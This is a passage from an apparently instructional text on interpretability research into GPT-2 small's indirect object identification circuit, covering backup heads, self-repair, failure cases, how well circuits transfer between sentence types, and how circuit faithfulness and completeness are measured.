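| Heads | Attention from END | Name whose logit they raise |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | mostly IO, like the name movers | " Mary" |
| 10.2, 11.9 | IO and S1 equally | both |
| 11.2 | more to S1 | mainly " John" |
| 9.7 | S2 | " John" |

Two of the backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, can't respond to the ablation, because they are in layer 9 and no name mover is in an earlier layer. Their measured effect can change only because later MLPs and the final layer normalisation process their unchanged output differently. Wang and colleagues selected heads by their effect after the ablation, not by how much it had grown, so heads like these could qualify.

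The negative name movers also changed. Both lowered the logit difference less than before, and 10.7 even began to raise it.

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit difference and a backup head adds 0.5, for a total of 3.5. If an experimenter removes the first head and the backup then adds 2.5, the logit difference falls to 2.5.

The removed head had a direct effect of 3, which is what it wrote toward the answer itself. Its total effect, the fall in the output when it is removed, is only 1. Self-repair is the gap between the two. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as

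$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE} = -1 - (-3) = 2$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the output and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the removed head's direct effect. They use the logit of the correct next token, but the formula works for a logit difference too.

The formula doesn't identify what caused the repair. If a negative head's contribution shrank from −2.5 to −0.5, the formula would also give a repair of 2, even if no head copied " Mary" more strongly. The result can also be negative for a helpful head if later components use its output and perform worse without it. The S-inhibition heads are an extreme case because they have almost no direct effect but a large total effect.

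In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers and measured the effect on IOI sentences. The average logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise mattered, the researchers removed the name movers again but froze the backups at their original outputs, which lowered the logit difference by another 0.57. The backups' direct effect had risen by 1.11, about twice that amount, so other components probably offset part of this second loss.

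Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The same happens in the toy example, where removing the main head alone does 1 unit of damage and removing the backup alone does 0.5, but removing both does 3.5.

### Copy suppression

Some of the repair in IOI doesn't require backup heads. Head 10.7 normally lowers the logit of " Mary" because the name movers predict it, a behaviour McDougall and colleagues call copy suppression. Without the name movers, the prediction is weaker, so 10.7 suppresses it less, which offsets some of the drop in the logit.

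McDougall and colleagues checked both halves of this mechanism in the head's weights. For the OV circuit, they calculated what the head would write if it attended to one token at a time. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. For the QK circuit, they used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent a prediction of that token, and the first MLP's output for each token as the key. For 95.7% of tokens, the query matched the same token's key best. The match was weaker when they used the first MLP's output for both the query and the key, so the head responds to predictions and not just to repeated tokens.

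They then removed the name movers and measured how the direct effect of every later head changed. To get each head's share of the self-repair, they divided its rise by the total change across those heads. The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39%.

Most of the rest came from backup heads. When a name mover copies a name, negative heads attend to that name more, while backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers therefore makes the backup heads attend more to " Mary" and copy it more strongly.

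It is less clear what signal the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues took the changes reaching these heads' queries and removed the part of the name movers' output that points toward " Mary" in the unembedding. This made little difference for most of the heads, so the signal must be mainly in the rest of the name movers' output, which the researchers could not fully interpret.

### The Hydra effect and the dropout hypothesis

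Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads form because of dropout, a training method that sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each step. A model trained this way has to perform well with parts missing, so it might learn heads that can take over when others are missing.

The main evidence against this comes from *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023). The paper studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, which was trained without dropout. The prompts asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. The researchers resample-ablated one attention layer at a time, using 15 replacements per prompt, and measured how much each layer contributed to the logit of the model's top answer.

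In their examples, removing an attention layer made a later one, layer 20, contribute substantially more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Late MLPs also contributed to the repair by lowering the top answer's logit less than they did in the intact model.

Across the whole dataset, McGrath and colleagues found that for most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation also disrupts later layers that use the layer's output. Direct and total effects were only weakly correlated except in late layers.

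Self-repair does not require dropout. Rushing and Nanda found it in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, and McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in those models. Copy suppression was weaker in Pythia than in GPT-2, but dropout may not be the reason, because Pythia also has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, while GPT-2 uses one matrix for both. Training the same model with and without dropout would be a better test of dropout's effect.

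Rushing and Nanda suggest another explanation, which they call speculative. In their iterative inference hypothesis, each layer improves on the current prediction, and heads in several layers can do the same job. The earliest of these heads does the job and produces a signal that it is done. If an experimenter removes that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job instead.

Two observations support this for IOI. The backup heads sometimes move names on ordinary text when nothing is ablated. They also begin to move names in IOI sentences when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Against the hypothesis, Rushing and Nanda note that previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, though they call this anecdotal.

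### Rescaling and opposing neurons

To test whether self-repair happens outside narrow tasks, Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several models running on ordinary text, usually a million tokens. For each head, they averaged the results over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the model did better without the head.

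Part of the repair came from the final layer normalisation, which divides the residual vector by a scale $S$. Removing a head often makes the vector shorter, so the new scale $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else responds, the change in a logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the scale ratio is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale repairs more than half of the 0.5 loss. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

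Rushing and Nanda put the contribution of rescaling at around 30%. In their summary, they call this a percentage of self-repair, but the calculation they describe divides by the head's direct effect. The calculation also sets negative values to 0, which raises the average. They advise reading the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

Rescaling should matter less for IOI, because a logit difference is much smaller than a typical logit. The same 2% adds only 0.07 to a difference of 3.5. Gong and colleagues tested this by holding the normalisation scales fixed during the ablation. About 80% of the growth in the backup heads' importance remained, so most of it has a cause other than rescaling.

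Individual MLP neurons can also produce self-repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. Copy suppression works the same way, with an attention head in place of the neuron.

A few neurons often account for much of the self-repair. In Llama-7B, the most important neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved depend on the prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron in the last layer was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

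### Does a backup switch on?

In the intact model, head 10.7 and the opposing neurons already oppose the head that is later ablated. The ablation removes what they were opposing but doesn't make them do anything new. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair in general works this way.

A single ablation can't test this, because it shows a component's response at only two points, before and after. Ahmad and colleagues instead change the signal in small steps. For IOI, they take a sentence and its partner, which has the two names exchanged. If a value inside the name movers is $a$ on the sentence and $a'$ on its partner, they set it to

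$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}$$

At a dose of $\lambda = 1$ the value is the original, at $\lambda = -1$ it is the partner's, and at $\lambda = 0$ it is halfway between the two and favours neither name.

At each dose, they measure how much a later head $r$ contributes by replacing its output with its output on the partner sentence and recording the fall in the logit difference. The partner run has its name movers set to the mirror-image dose. The proposed law is

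$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the contribution that doesn't depend on the name movers, and $\gamma_r$ is a fixed slope. Mathematicians call this straight-line relationship affine. A head with a negative slope opposes the name movers, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight.

The backup in the toy example would fit the law with $\text{own}_r = 2.5$ and $\gamma_r = -2$. Its contribution of 0.5 in the intact model is then 2.5 of its own minus 2 in opposition. A backup that switches on only after the signal has gone would give the same results before and after a complete ablation, but not in between:

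| Dose $\lambda$ | Fixed opposing response | Backup that switches on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 (signal removed) | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Ahmad and colleagues changed the dose in heads 9.6 and 9.9 and measured ten heads in layers 10 and 11, the only layers this change can affect. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by 11.2 at −0.13. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 showed no measurable response. Head 11.10 had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the researchers also set the dose in 10.7, so 11.10 seems to receive much of the name movers' signal through 10.7.

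The count of seven in ten overstates the evidence about backup heads, because only four of the seven (10.2, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9) are among the original eight backups. The other three are 10.7, name mover 10.0, and 11.6, which Ahmad and colleagues list as a backup but Wang and colleagues do not. Of the remaining four original backups, two show no measurable response, and the intervention cannot affect the two in layer 9. The slopes of the four backups that follow the law add up to only about −0.25.

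The straight line is also an approximation that holds only for doses between −1 and 1. Beyond that range, most of the responses level off. The researchers checked the line at doses of 0.5 and −0.5, which lie between the doses they used to fit it. This rules out an abrupt switch for the heads that passed, but not a gentle curve. In their main experiments, on a true-or-false task in four larger models, a quadratic curve predicted the responses at the extra doses better than the line did. The list of GPT-2 heads that pass also depends somewhat on which data are included. Leaving out the intact model's data makes two of them fail and makes head 8.10, which the name movers can't affect, appear to pass.

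Gong and colleagues describe the same heads as dormant backups that activate when the name movers are ablated. They rank heads by how much more damage removing each one does after that ablation than before it. This ranking places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examines only the intact model. The comparison favors their method because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by their effect after the same ablation. When other sets of three heads that did similar damage were removed instead, the figure was only 40%, which shows that the response is specific to the name movers.

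These results don't require a switch. Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers in stages and found that the backups' response grew with each stage, as a proportional response would. McDougall and colleagues found that name movers already reduce the backup heads' attention to names in the intact model, which also suggests that no switch is needed. An ablation doesn't change any weights, so the rule governing a backup's response must exist beforehand. The shape of that rule is still an open question, but the evidence favours a gradual response for the four original backups that Ahmad and colleagues could fit.

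Mean ablation, which replaces a value with its average, applies a different dose to each sentence. If the value is 3 on a sentence and 1 on its partner, the midpoint is 2, and an average of 2.2 gives a dose of 0.2, close to neutral. If the two values are 2.1 and 1.9, the same average gives a dose of 2, which strengthens the original signal instead of removing it. Mean ablation gave doses outside the range from −1 to 1 on 8% of sentence pairs for head 9.9 and on 40% for head 9.6.

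### What to report after an ablation

A small total effect can mean that a head does little or that other components make up for its loss. Measuring the head's direct effect on the intact run separates these cases when the head writes to the answer itself. The toy example shows which other measurements help:

| Measurement | Toy result |
|---|---|
| Main head's direct effect, nothing removed | 3 |
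| Fall when the main head is removed | 1 |
| Change in the backup's direct effect | +2 |
| Fall when only the backup is removed | 0.5 |
| Fall when both are removed | 3.5 |
| Fall when the main head is removed and the backup is frozen | 3 |

A student who reported only the second row would conclude that the main head accounts for less than a third of the logit difference. Including the first and third rows shows how much repair took place and where. The last two rows test whether the suspected backup head produces the behaviour.

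For GPT-2 small, the third row should plot every later head's direct effect before and after the ablation. It should include the negative heads, because a search for heads that newly copy " Mary" would miss their share of the repair. Both measurements should use the same normalisation scale, so that rescaling doesn't look like a change in the heads. The report should also name the type of ablation. Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation because it changes the length of the residual vector most.

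Path patching a head directly to the logits avoids much of the self-repair problem because the other heads are frozen and can't compensate, though MLPs and the final layer normalisation still can.

Rushing and Nanda think self-repair seldom hides an important head completely on ordinary text. Repair there is usually partial, and a few heads matter so much more than the others that they still stand out. On a narrow task, repair can be nearly complete, as when all three name movers are removed from the IOI circuit.

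## How names and templates change the result

Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 across their 15 sentence templates. The standard deviation was about 40% of the mean, or roughly 1.4, and they had no good hypothesis for why. They suspected that the model uses a slightly different circuit for each template, and that they had found the one most active across the whole set.

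With that much variation, the model is bound to get some sentences wrong. Zero is 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so if the scores followed a bell curve, about 0.6% of sentences would score below zero. The measured share is 0.7%.

### Lisa and Katie

An average over random sentences doesn't show which ones fail. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ronakrm ran GPT-2 small on all of the roughly 9 million sentences that the BABA templates allow with the original names, places and objects. The model scored the subject above the indirect object in 1.348% of them, or about 125,000 sentences.

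The model does much worse on some pairs of names than on others. When Lisa is the subject and Katie the indirect object, the logit difference averages only 0.02, with a standard deviation of 1.19, so the model probably gets about half of these sentences wrong. With Lisa as the subject and Alicia, Michelle, Samantha or Lindsay as the indirect object, the average is between 0.20 and 0.28.

The post's summary, "For Lisa, GPT-2 does not do IOI", is too strong. Across all indirect objects, sentences with Lisa as the subject average about 1.8, and roughly 9% of them would fail if the values follow a bell curve. Lisa is the subject in only about 1% of all sentences, so those sentences would account for about 7% of all failures.

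The post doesn't explain why Lisa is difficult. The model may favour " Lisa" over " Katie" whatever the sentence. A student can test this by swapping the two names' roles. If a fixed preference is the cause, the model should do unusually well when Katie is the subject and " Lisa" is the right answer.

The larger models fail far less often, on 0.044% of the sentences for GPT-2 medium and 0.064% for GPT-2 large. ronakrm found no similar cluster of names in either model.

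### What counts as a right answer

Published accuracy figures for GPT-2 small range from about 80% to over 99%, largely because studies measure different things. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) had the model generate three tokens and checked whether the first word was the indirect object's name. If the model wrote " the" or " his", they counted it as a failure, even if the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one.

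| Source | Sentences | What counts as correct | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 100,000, sampled | right name scores above the other name | 99.3% |
| ronakrm | about 9 million, all BABA | same | 98.7% |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | 300, sampled | right name is the first word written | 79.7% |

Moghadasi and Ghaderi say their 79.7% is within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but the original paper reports an accuracy of 99.3%, on the easier criterion.

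Under the stricter criterion, the failure rate depends heavily on the object in the sentence. When the object was "the keys", the model failed on 42 of 45 prompts. With the other seven objects, it failed on 19 of 255. Across five random samples of prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%. The model likely fails on "the keys" because "gave the keys to" is often followed by "the", as in "the driver". The published results don't break down the wrong outputs. Printing the 42 outputs would show whether the model wrote the wrong name or no name at all.

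A feature that predicts failure does not necessarily cause it. The internal feature that best predicted failure had the automatic label "cryptographic keys", which suggests that a second meaning of "keys" causes the errors. But removing that feature did not improve accuracy on the prompts with keys, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%. In four of the five samples, a different feature predicted failure best.

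The two criteria also explain why 1.348% and 0.7% are easier to compare with each other than with 20%. Still, the exhaustive run's error rate (1.348%) is nearly twice the original sample's (0.7%), and with 100,000 sentences, that gap is too large to be chance. The exhaustive run left out ABBA sentences, but there's little reason to think BABA sentences are harder, so the set-ups probably differ in some other way too.

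### Repeating the indirect object

The published algorithm removes every repeated name, which let Wang and colleagues design passages that should mislead the model. One inserts "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that both names occur twice. As a control, they made the middle sentence about John instead.

| Middle sentence | Logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
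|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Repeats the subject | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Repeats the indirect object | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The control shows that the extra sentence alone doesn't hurt performance. But the attack only partly works. If the model followed the algorithm exactly, it would have no name left to output and should do no better than chance. It still ranks the right name higher in more than three quarters of cases.

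Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, investigated what the model does instead. Their DoubleIO prompts mention the indirect object twice, by inserting "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to". TripleIO prompts also add "Mary sat on a bench". They compared the full model with the published circuit, running the circuit with everything outside it mean-ablated:

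| Prompts | Full model | Published circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model's logit difference of 2.12 on DoubleIO means " Mary" is about eight times as likely as " John", with 89% of their combined probability. The paper also describes this as choosing the right name 89% of the time, which doesn't follow from an average logit difference.

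Oddly, the circuit does better than the model it is supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues attribute this to how they ran the circuit, and call the effect S2 Hacking. In the published circuit, the duplicate token and induction heads act only at S2. On a DoubleIO prompt they should also respond to the second " Mary", but that position is outside the circuit, so the ablation removes their response there. The S-inhibition heads then receive a signal only about " John", the name to avoid, so the experimental setup in effect determines which repeated name the circuit ignores.

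In the full model, head 8.6 gives about equal attention to the second " Mary" and the second " John", while in the isolated circuit it attends to " John" more than twice as much. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mainly to the second " John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still usually gets the answer right.

To build a circuit for the new prompts, the researchers restored the missing inputs from the repeated " Mary". They added 10 edges to the original 110 for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO, with no new heads. The enlarged circuits reached 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference, respectively. Since the search began with the published circuit and added to it, the reported 100% overlap in heads is partly a result of the method. Path patching on the new prompts provides better evidence, since it again identified the same name movers and S-inhibition heads.

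The order of the names also matters. On DoubleIO prompts, the model's logit difference averages 2.83 when the indirect object comes first and 1.20 when the subject does. Previous token head 2.2 may contribute to this difference, because it attends much more strongly to whichever name appears first. The paper doesn't work out in detail how the model chooses between two repeated names.

### Testing a circuit on other kinds of sentence

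Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran a broader test. They found a separate circuit for each of several kinds of IOI sentence, then tested every circuit on the other kinds. The variants include:

- filler: the usual sentence, with "Mary was talking on the phone" inserted before John gives the drink
- passive: "When Mary and John went to the store, John was given drink by"
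- three-person: Sam joins Mary and John at the store, John and Mary give the drink together, and the right answer is " Sam"
- letters: "Person X" and "Person Y" replace the names, and the prompt ends in "Person X gave a drink to Person"

In the passive sentence, Mary is the giver, so the answer is no longer an indirect object, although it's still the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small is right on 94.8% of the passive prompts but only 68.4% of the filler prompts and 60.8% of the three-person prompts.

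Each circuit consists of the 5% of edges with the highest EAP-IG scores on 600 prompts. A score of 1 means that the circuit has the same logit difference as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than a model with every edge replaced. These are some of the results for GPT-2 small:

| Circuit found on | Two-person | Filler | Passive | Three-person | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person, both name orders | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
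| Two-person, BABA only | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| The kind being tested | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

The ordinary two-person circuit works about as well on passive sentences as the passive circuit does (0.55 against 0.52), but it does worse on three-person sentences than the three-person circuit does (0.42 against 0.56). Rai and colleagues count a transfer as failed when the shortfall is larger than they would expect from the choice of test sentences. In GPT-2 small, circuits transferred in only one direction for six of the seven pairs of variants they compared, and in neither direction for the seventh, names against letters.

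The middle row is a reason to be careful with that count, because the circuit found on BABA sentences beats the passive, filler and three-person circuits on their own sentences, by a wide margin in the first two cases. A separate mechanism for passive sentences can't explain this, since it should give the passive circuit the advantage on them. The search seems to find better circuits on some datasets than on others, and the allowance for noise covers only the test sentences, not the sentences used for the search.

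The search method also affects the result. When the researchers ablated edges directly instead of estimating their effects, the two-person and filler circuits worked equally well on each other's sentences, which fits the reuse that Nainani and colleagues found. The name and letter circuits still failed to transfer in either direction, with scores of 0.62 against 0.90 and 0.65 against 0.94. They also failed in both directions in the two larger models the researchers tested, so this pair is the most reliable sign of a real difference.

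The letter prompts do offer the model another way to predict a letter. They end in "Person", which has already appeared three times, followed by X, Y and X, so an induction head at END could attend directly to the letters. In prompts ending in "gave a drink to", the only earlier " to" comes before " the", so the same head would attend to " the" instead of a name.

A circuit can score well on a mixed dataset even if the model uses more than one mechanism for it. Rai and colleagues mixed IOI sentences half and half with repeated lists of names, which the model can continue by induction. The circuit found on IOI alone scored 0.24 on the lists, and the one found on lists alone scored −0.47 on IOI. The circuit found on the mixture scored 0.63 on both. Most of its edges came from one or the other of the two separate circuits, so the search had combined them. It could combine circuits for 15 templates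 in the same way, without any sign that it had done so.

### Heads shared with another task

Quite different tasks can use mostly the same heads, so finding the same heads in two variants is weaker evidence for a single circuit than it looks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared IOI with a task called Colored Objects. The prompt lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to name the colour of one. They used GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small does poorly on this task.

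The IOI circuit was also reproduced in GPT-2 medium, which preferred the right name on all 1,000 test sentences. One part of the circuit works differently there. Head 19.1, the most important head for the logit difference, attends to S2 and lowers the logit of the wrong name, while the negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the right one.

Among the top 2% of heads for each task, 25 of 32 (78%) appeared in both circuits. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy the answer, but the signal between them differs. In IOI, inhibition heads steer the mover heads' attention away from the repeated name. In Colored Objects, three "content gatherer" heads pass on which object the question is about. Blocking these heads from attending to the question reduced accuracy to 35%, close to a random choice among the three colours.

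The S-inhibition heads are still active in Colored Objects, but they spread their signal over all the colours and slightly hurt performance. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads in the middle layers to make this part of the circuit behave as it does in IOI, and accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. The name movers and S-inhibition heads therefore seem to be general components for choosing among words in the prompt. To tell whether two kinds of sentence use the same circuit, a student needs to know which heads take part and what signals they send one another.

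### One circuit or several

The evidence suggests that GPT-2 small uses one circuit for sentences about two named people, though the circuit's inputs and strength vary. Path patching finds the same main heads when a name is repeated, and a circuit found on BABA sentences also works well on passives. The spread in logit differences is consistent with a single circuit, because a bias toward certain names can raise or lower the score without changing the circuit. When letters replace the names, a partly separate mechanism is more likely.

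The results could still differ between the 15 templates, because Wang and colleagues averaged over them and nobody in these studies compared them one by one. This evidence also doesn't show whether the circuit makes the same mistakes as the model, for example on Lisa and Katie, which is part of the question of whether the circuit is complete.

### A small class experiment

Students can test for a shared mechanism by moving the S-inhibition signal from one sentence template to another. If the model uses the same circuit for both templates, the name movers in one should be able to use the signal from the other. The experiment needs about 100 sentences from each template, A and B, with the two names joined by "and".

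1. Run the A sentences, but take the outputs of heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 at END from other A sentences with unrelated names. Do this once with donors that repeat the name in the same place, first or second, and once with donors that repeat the other one.
2. Subtract the second average logit difference from the first. Call this the swing. In the original experiment on the token and position signals, it was about 4.4.
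3. Repeat both runs with donors from B, and divide the new swing by the old one.
4. Exchange A and B and do the same again.

A ratio near 1 means that B's heads produce a signal that A's name movers can use. A ratio near 0 suggests separate mechanisms, provided that B has a large swing with its own donors. If that swing is small, these four heads do little in B, and the student should look for the heads that replace them. Using the swing also guards against mistaking general damage from the patch for a signal, since such damage should lower both averages.

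The test could first compare two of the original templates, then compare names with letters, where the published circuits fail to transfer. A high ratio between the templates and a low one between names and letters would support the reading above. If the ratio is also low between ordinary templates, the published circuit is probably an average of several circuits. Running the same test on the outputs of heads 0.1, 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9 at S2 shows whether the earlier half of the circuit is shared.

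## Whether the name circuit is complete

GPT-2 small keeps 87% of its logit difference when every attention head outside the 26-head circuit is fixed at its average output. That doesn't show the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, so Wang and colleagues checked it against three criteria: faithfulness, completeness and minimality. It passed the easier checks but failed the hardest one. Later researchers found further gaps, and adding more heads would fill only some of them.

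### Why faithfulness is not enough

Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the heads in the circuit $C$ run normally and every other head outputs its average over ABC prompts. $M$ is the full model, and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the heads in $K$.

| Criterion | Quantity | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $\lvert F(M) - F(C) \rvert$ | small |
| Completeness | $\lvert F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K) \rvert$ | small for every set $K$ of the circuit's parts |
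| Minimality | $\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) \rvert$ | for every part $v$, large for at least one $K$ that doesn't contain $v$ |

Suppose a model has two identical chains of heads, $C_1$ and $C_2$, joined by OR. Its logit difference is 3 if at least one chain works and 0 if neither does. An explanation that contains only $C_1$ also scores 3, so it is perfectly faithful but leaves out half of the mechanism. The completeness test reveals the omission when $K = C_1$ is removed from both the explanation and the model. The explanation then scores 0, while the model still scores 3 through $C_2$.

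The same example shows why minimality lets the experimenter choose $K$. If the explanation contains both chains, removing one part of $C_1$ doesn't change the score because $C_2$ still works. Once the experimenter removes $C_2$, removing the same part of $C_1$ lowers the score from 3 to 0, which shows that the part contributes.

### How the circuit scored

The published circuit's faithfulness gap is 0.46, compared with the full model's logit difference of 3.56. An exact completeness test would have to check every subset $K$ of the circuit's 26 heads, about 67 million in all ($2^{26}$), so Wang and colleagues sampled subsets in three ways. Removing random sets of heads, or one whole class at a time, gave small incompleteness scores. They also built sets greedily, adding one head at a time to maximize the score, which reached 3.09.

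The completeness gap is 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. It measures how far apart the logit differences of the circuit and the model can be after the same heads are removed from both. The faithfulness result is also 87%, but that is the share of the logit difference that the circuit keeps. The greedy sets usually mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers left explaining their effect to future work. Some components missing from the circuit may matter only after other heads are removed, as backup heads do.

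For minimality, the researchers found a $K$ for every head such that removing the head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's total, or about 0.04. This test is easy to pass because they could pick the most favourable $K$ for each head.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also tests a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative name movers, the backup heads or the weaker members of other classes. Its faithfulness gap is only 0.1, so by that measure it does better than the full circuit, probably because the effects of its omissions offset each other. Removing only the negative name movers raises the full circuit's score to 4.07, and removing the other heads as well lowers it to near the whole model's score of 3.56.

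Removing heads at random or a whole class at a time shows that the simpler circuit is less complete than the larger one, which has 13 more heads. After losing the same heads, the model does much better than the simpler circuit. But in the worst cases found by a greedy search, both circuits have similarly large incompleteness scores.

### The same circuit under other ablations

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. The studies differed in six choices:

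- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths
- which replacement value to use
- which token positions to include
- whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

Wang and colleagues describe the IOI circuit by its connections but test it by ablating whole heads. Their diagram shows head 5.5 reaching the name movers through the S-inhibition heads, but during the test its output at S2 remains in the residual stream, where the name movers can also read it directly. Ablating connections would block this direct route.

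The replacement value also changes what the circuit has to do. ABC averages preserve the information that a name could come next, so the circuit doesn't have to supply it, as it would if the replacement values were zeros. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested how the 26-head circuit's score depends on the values that replace the other heads' outputs. On their scale, the full model scores 1 and a circuit with no heads scores 0. The circuit scored 0.956 with averages over ABC prompts, 0.906 with constants trained to keep the predictions close to the full model's, and 0.644 with outputs from a single ABC prompt. The last score may be lower because the names and objects in a single prompt disturb the answer, an effect that averaging would reduce.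 The 0.956 can't be compared directly with the original 87%, because the prompts and the scale are different.

### Three hypothesis tests

A faithfulness score doesn't come with a threshold for passing. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, instead worked out what an ideal circuit would do and tested for it statistically:

| Test | What an ideal circuit would do | IOI circuit | Induction circuit |
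|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | score higher than the model on about half of the prompts and lower on the rest | fails | fails |
| Independence | leave nothing behind when removed, so that the remaining model's score is unrelated to the full model's | fails | passes |
| Minimality | lose more from the removal of any of its edges than from the removal of an irrelevant one | fails | passes |

Two circuits written into a model by hand passed all three tests. Shi and colleagues call the tests stringent and note that even the circuits that failed are far from random selections of parts.

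The equivalence test ignores the size of the difference between the circuit's score and the model's. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored 2 too high on half of them and 2 too low on the other half would pass. A circuit can also fail the independence test merely because the rest of the model favours certain names, since that is enough to make the remainder's score vary with the full model's. Failing this test therefore shows that relevant information remains outside the circuit, but not that there is a second mechanism there.

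The minimality result conflicts with the original one, partly because the two tests treat backup components differently. Shi and colleagues remove each of the circuit's edges while keeping all the others in place. They compare the effect with that of removing an irrelevant edge, which they measure by adding random paths to the circuit and then removing edges from those paths. In the model with two chains joined by OR, every edge would look unnecessary, because the other chain would still work without it. The IOI circuit includes eight backup heads, so some of the edges that failed the test may be backups.

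### The model's errors

GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name on 884 of the 100,000 prompts in the test set used by Zhang and colleagues. They checked how often a circuit prefers the same name as the model, separately for prompts that the model gets right and prompts that it gets wrong:

| Circuit | Replacement outside it | Faithfulness | Agreement, model right | Agreement, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
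| Published, 26 heads | ABC average | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Published, 26 heads | one ABC prompt | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Published, 26 heads | trained constant | 0.906 | about 100% | 10.0% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | ABC average | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | ABC average | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |

There are only two candidate names, so a circuit that disagrees with the model's wrong answer gives the right one. With ABC averages, the published circuit therefore answers correctly on about 85% of the prompts the model gets wrong. These prompts are so rare that they barely affect an average score. Always choosing the name that appears once would match the model on 99.1% of all prompts, slightly more than the published circuit's 98.8%.

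The automated searches did little better, although their objective was to match the model's full output distribution, including its mistakes. Even the EAP-IG circuit, with a fifth of the model's edges, failed to reproduce more than half of the model's errors. In a separate ACDC search, giving errors half of the total weight raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

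Near-ties don't explain why the published circuit agrees with the model less often on the model's errors than on its correct answers. A small disturbance could flip an answer when the model's preference is weak, so the researchers paired errors with correct answers where the preference was about equally weak. With ABC averages, the circuit agreed with the model on 94.9% of these correct answers and 14.8% of the errors.

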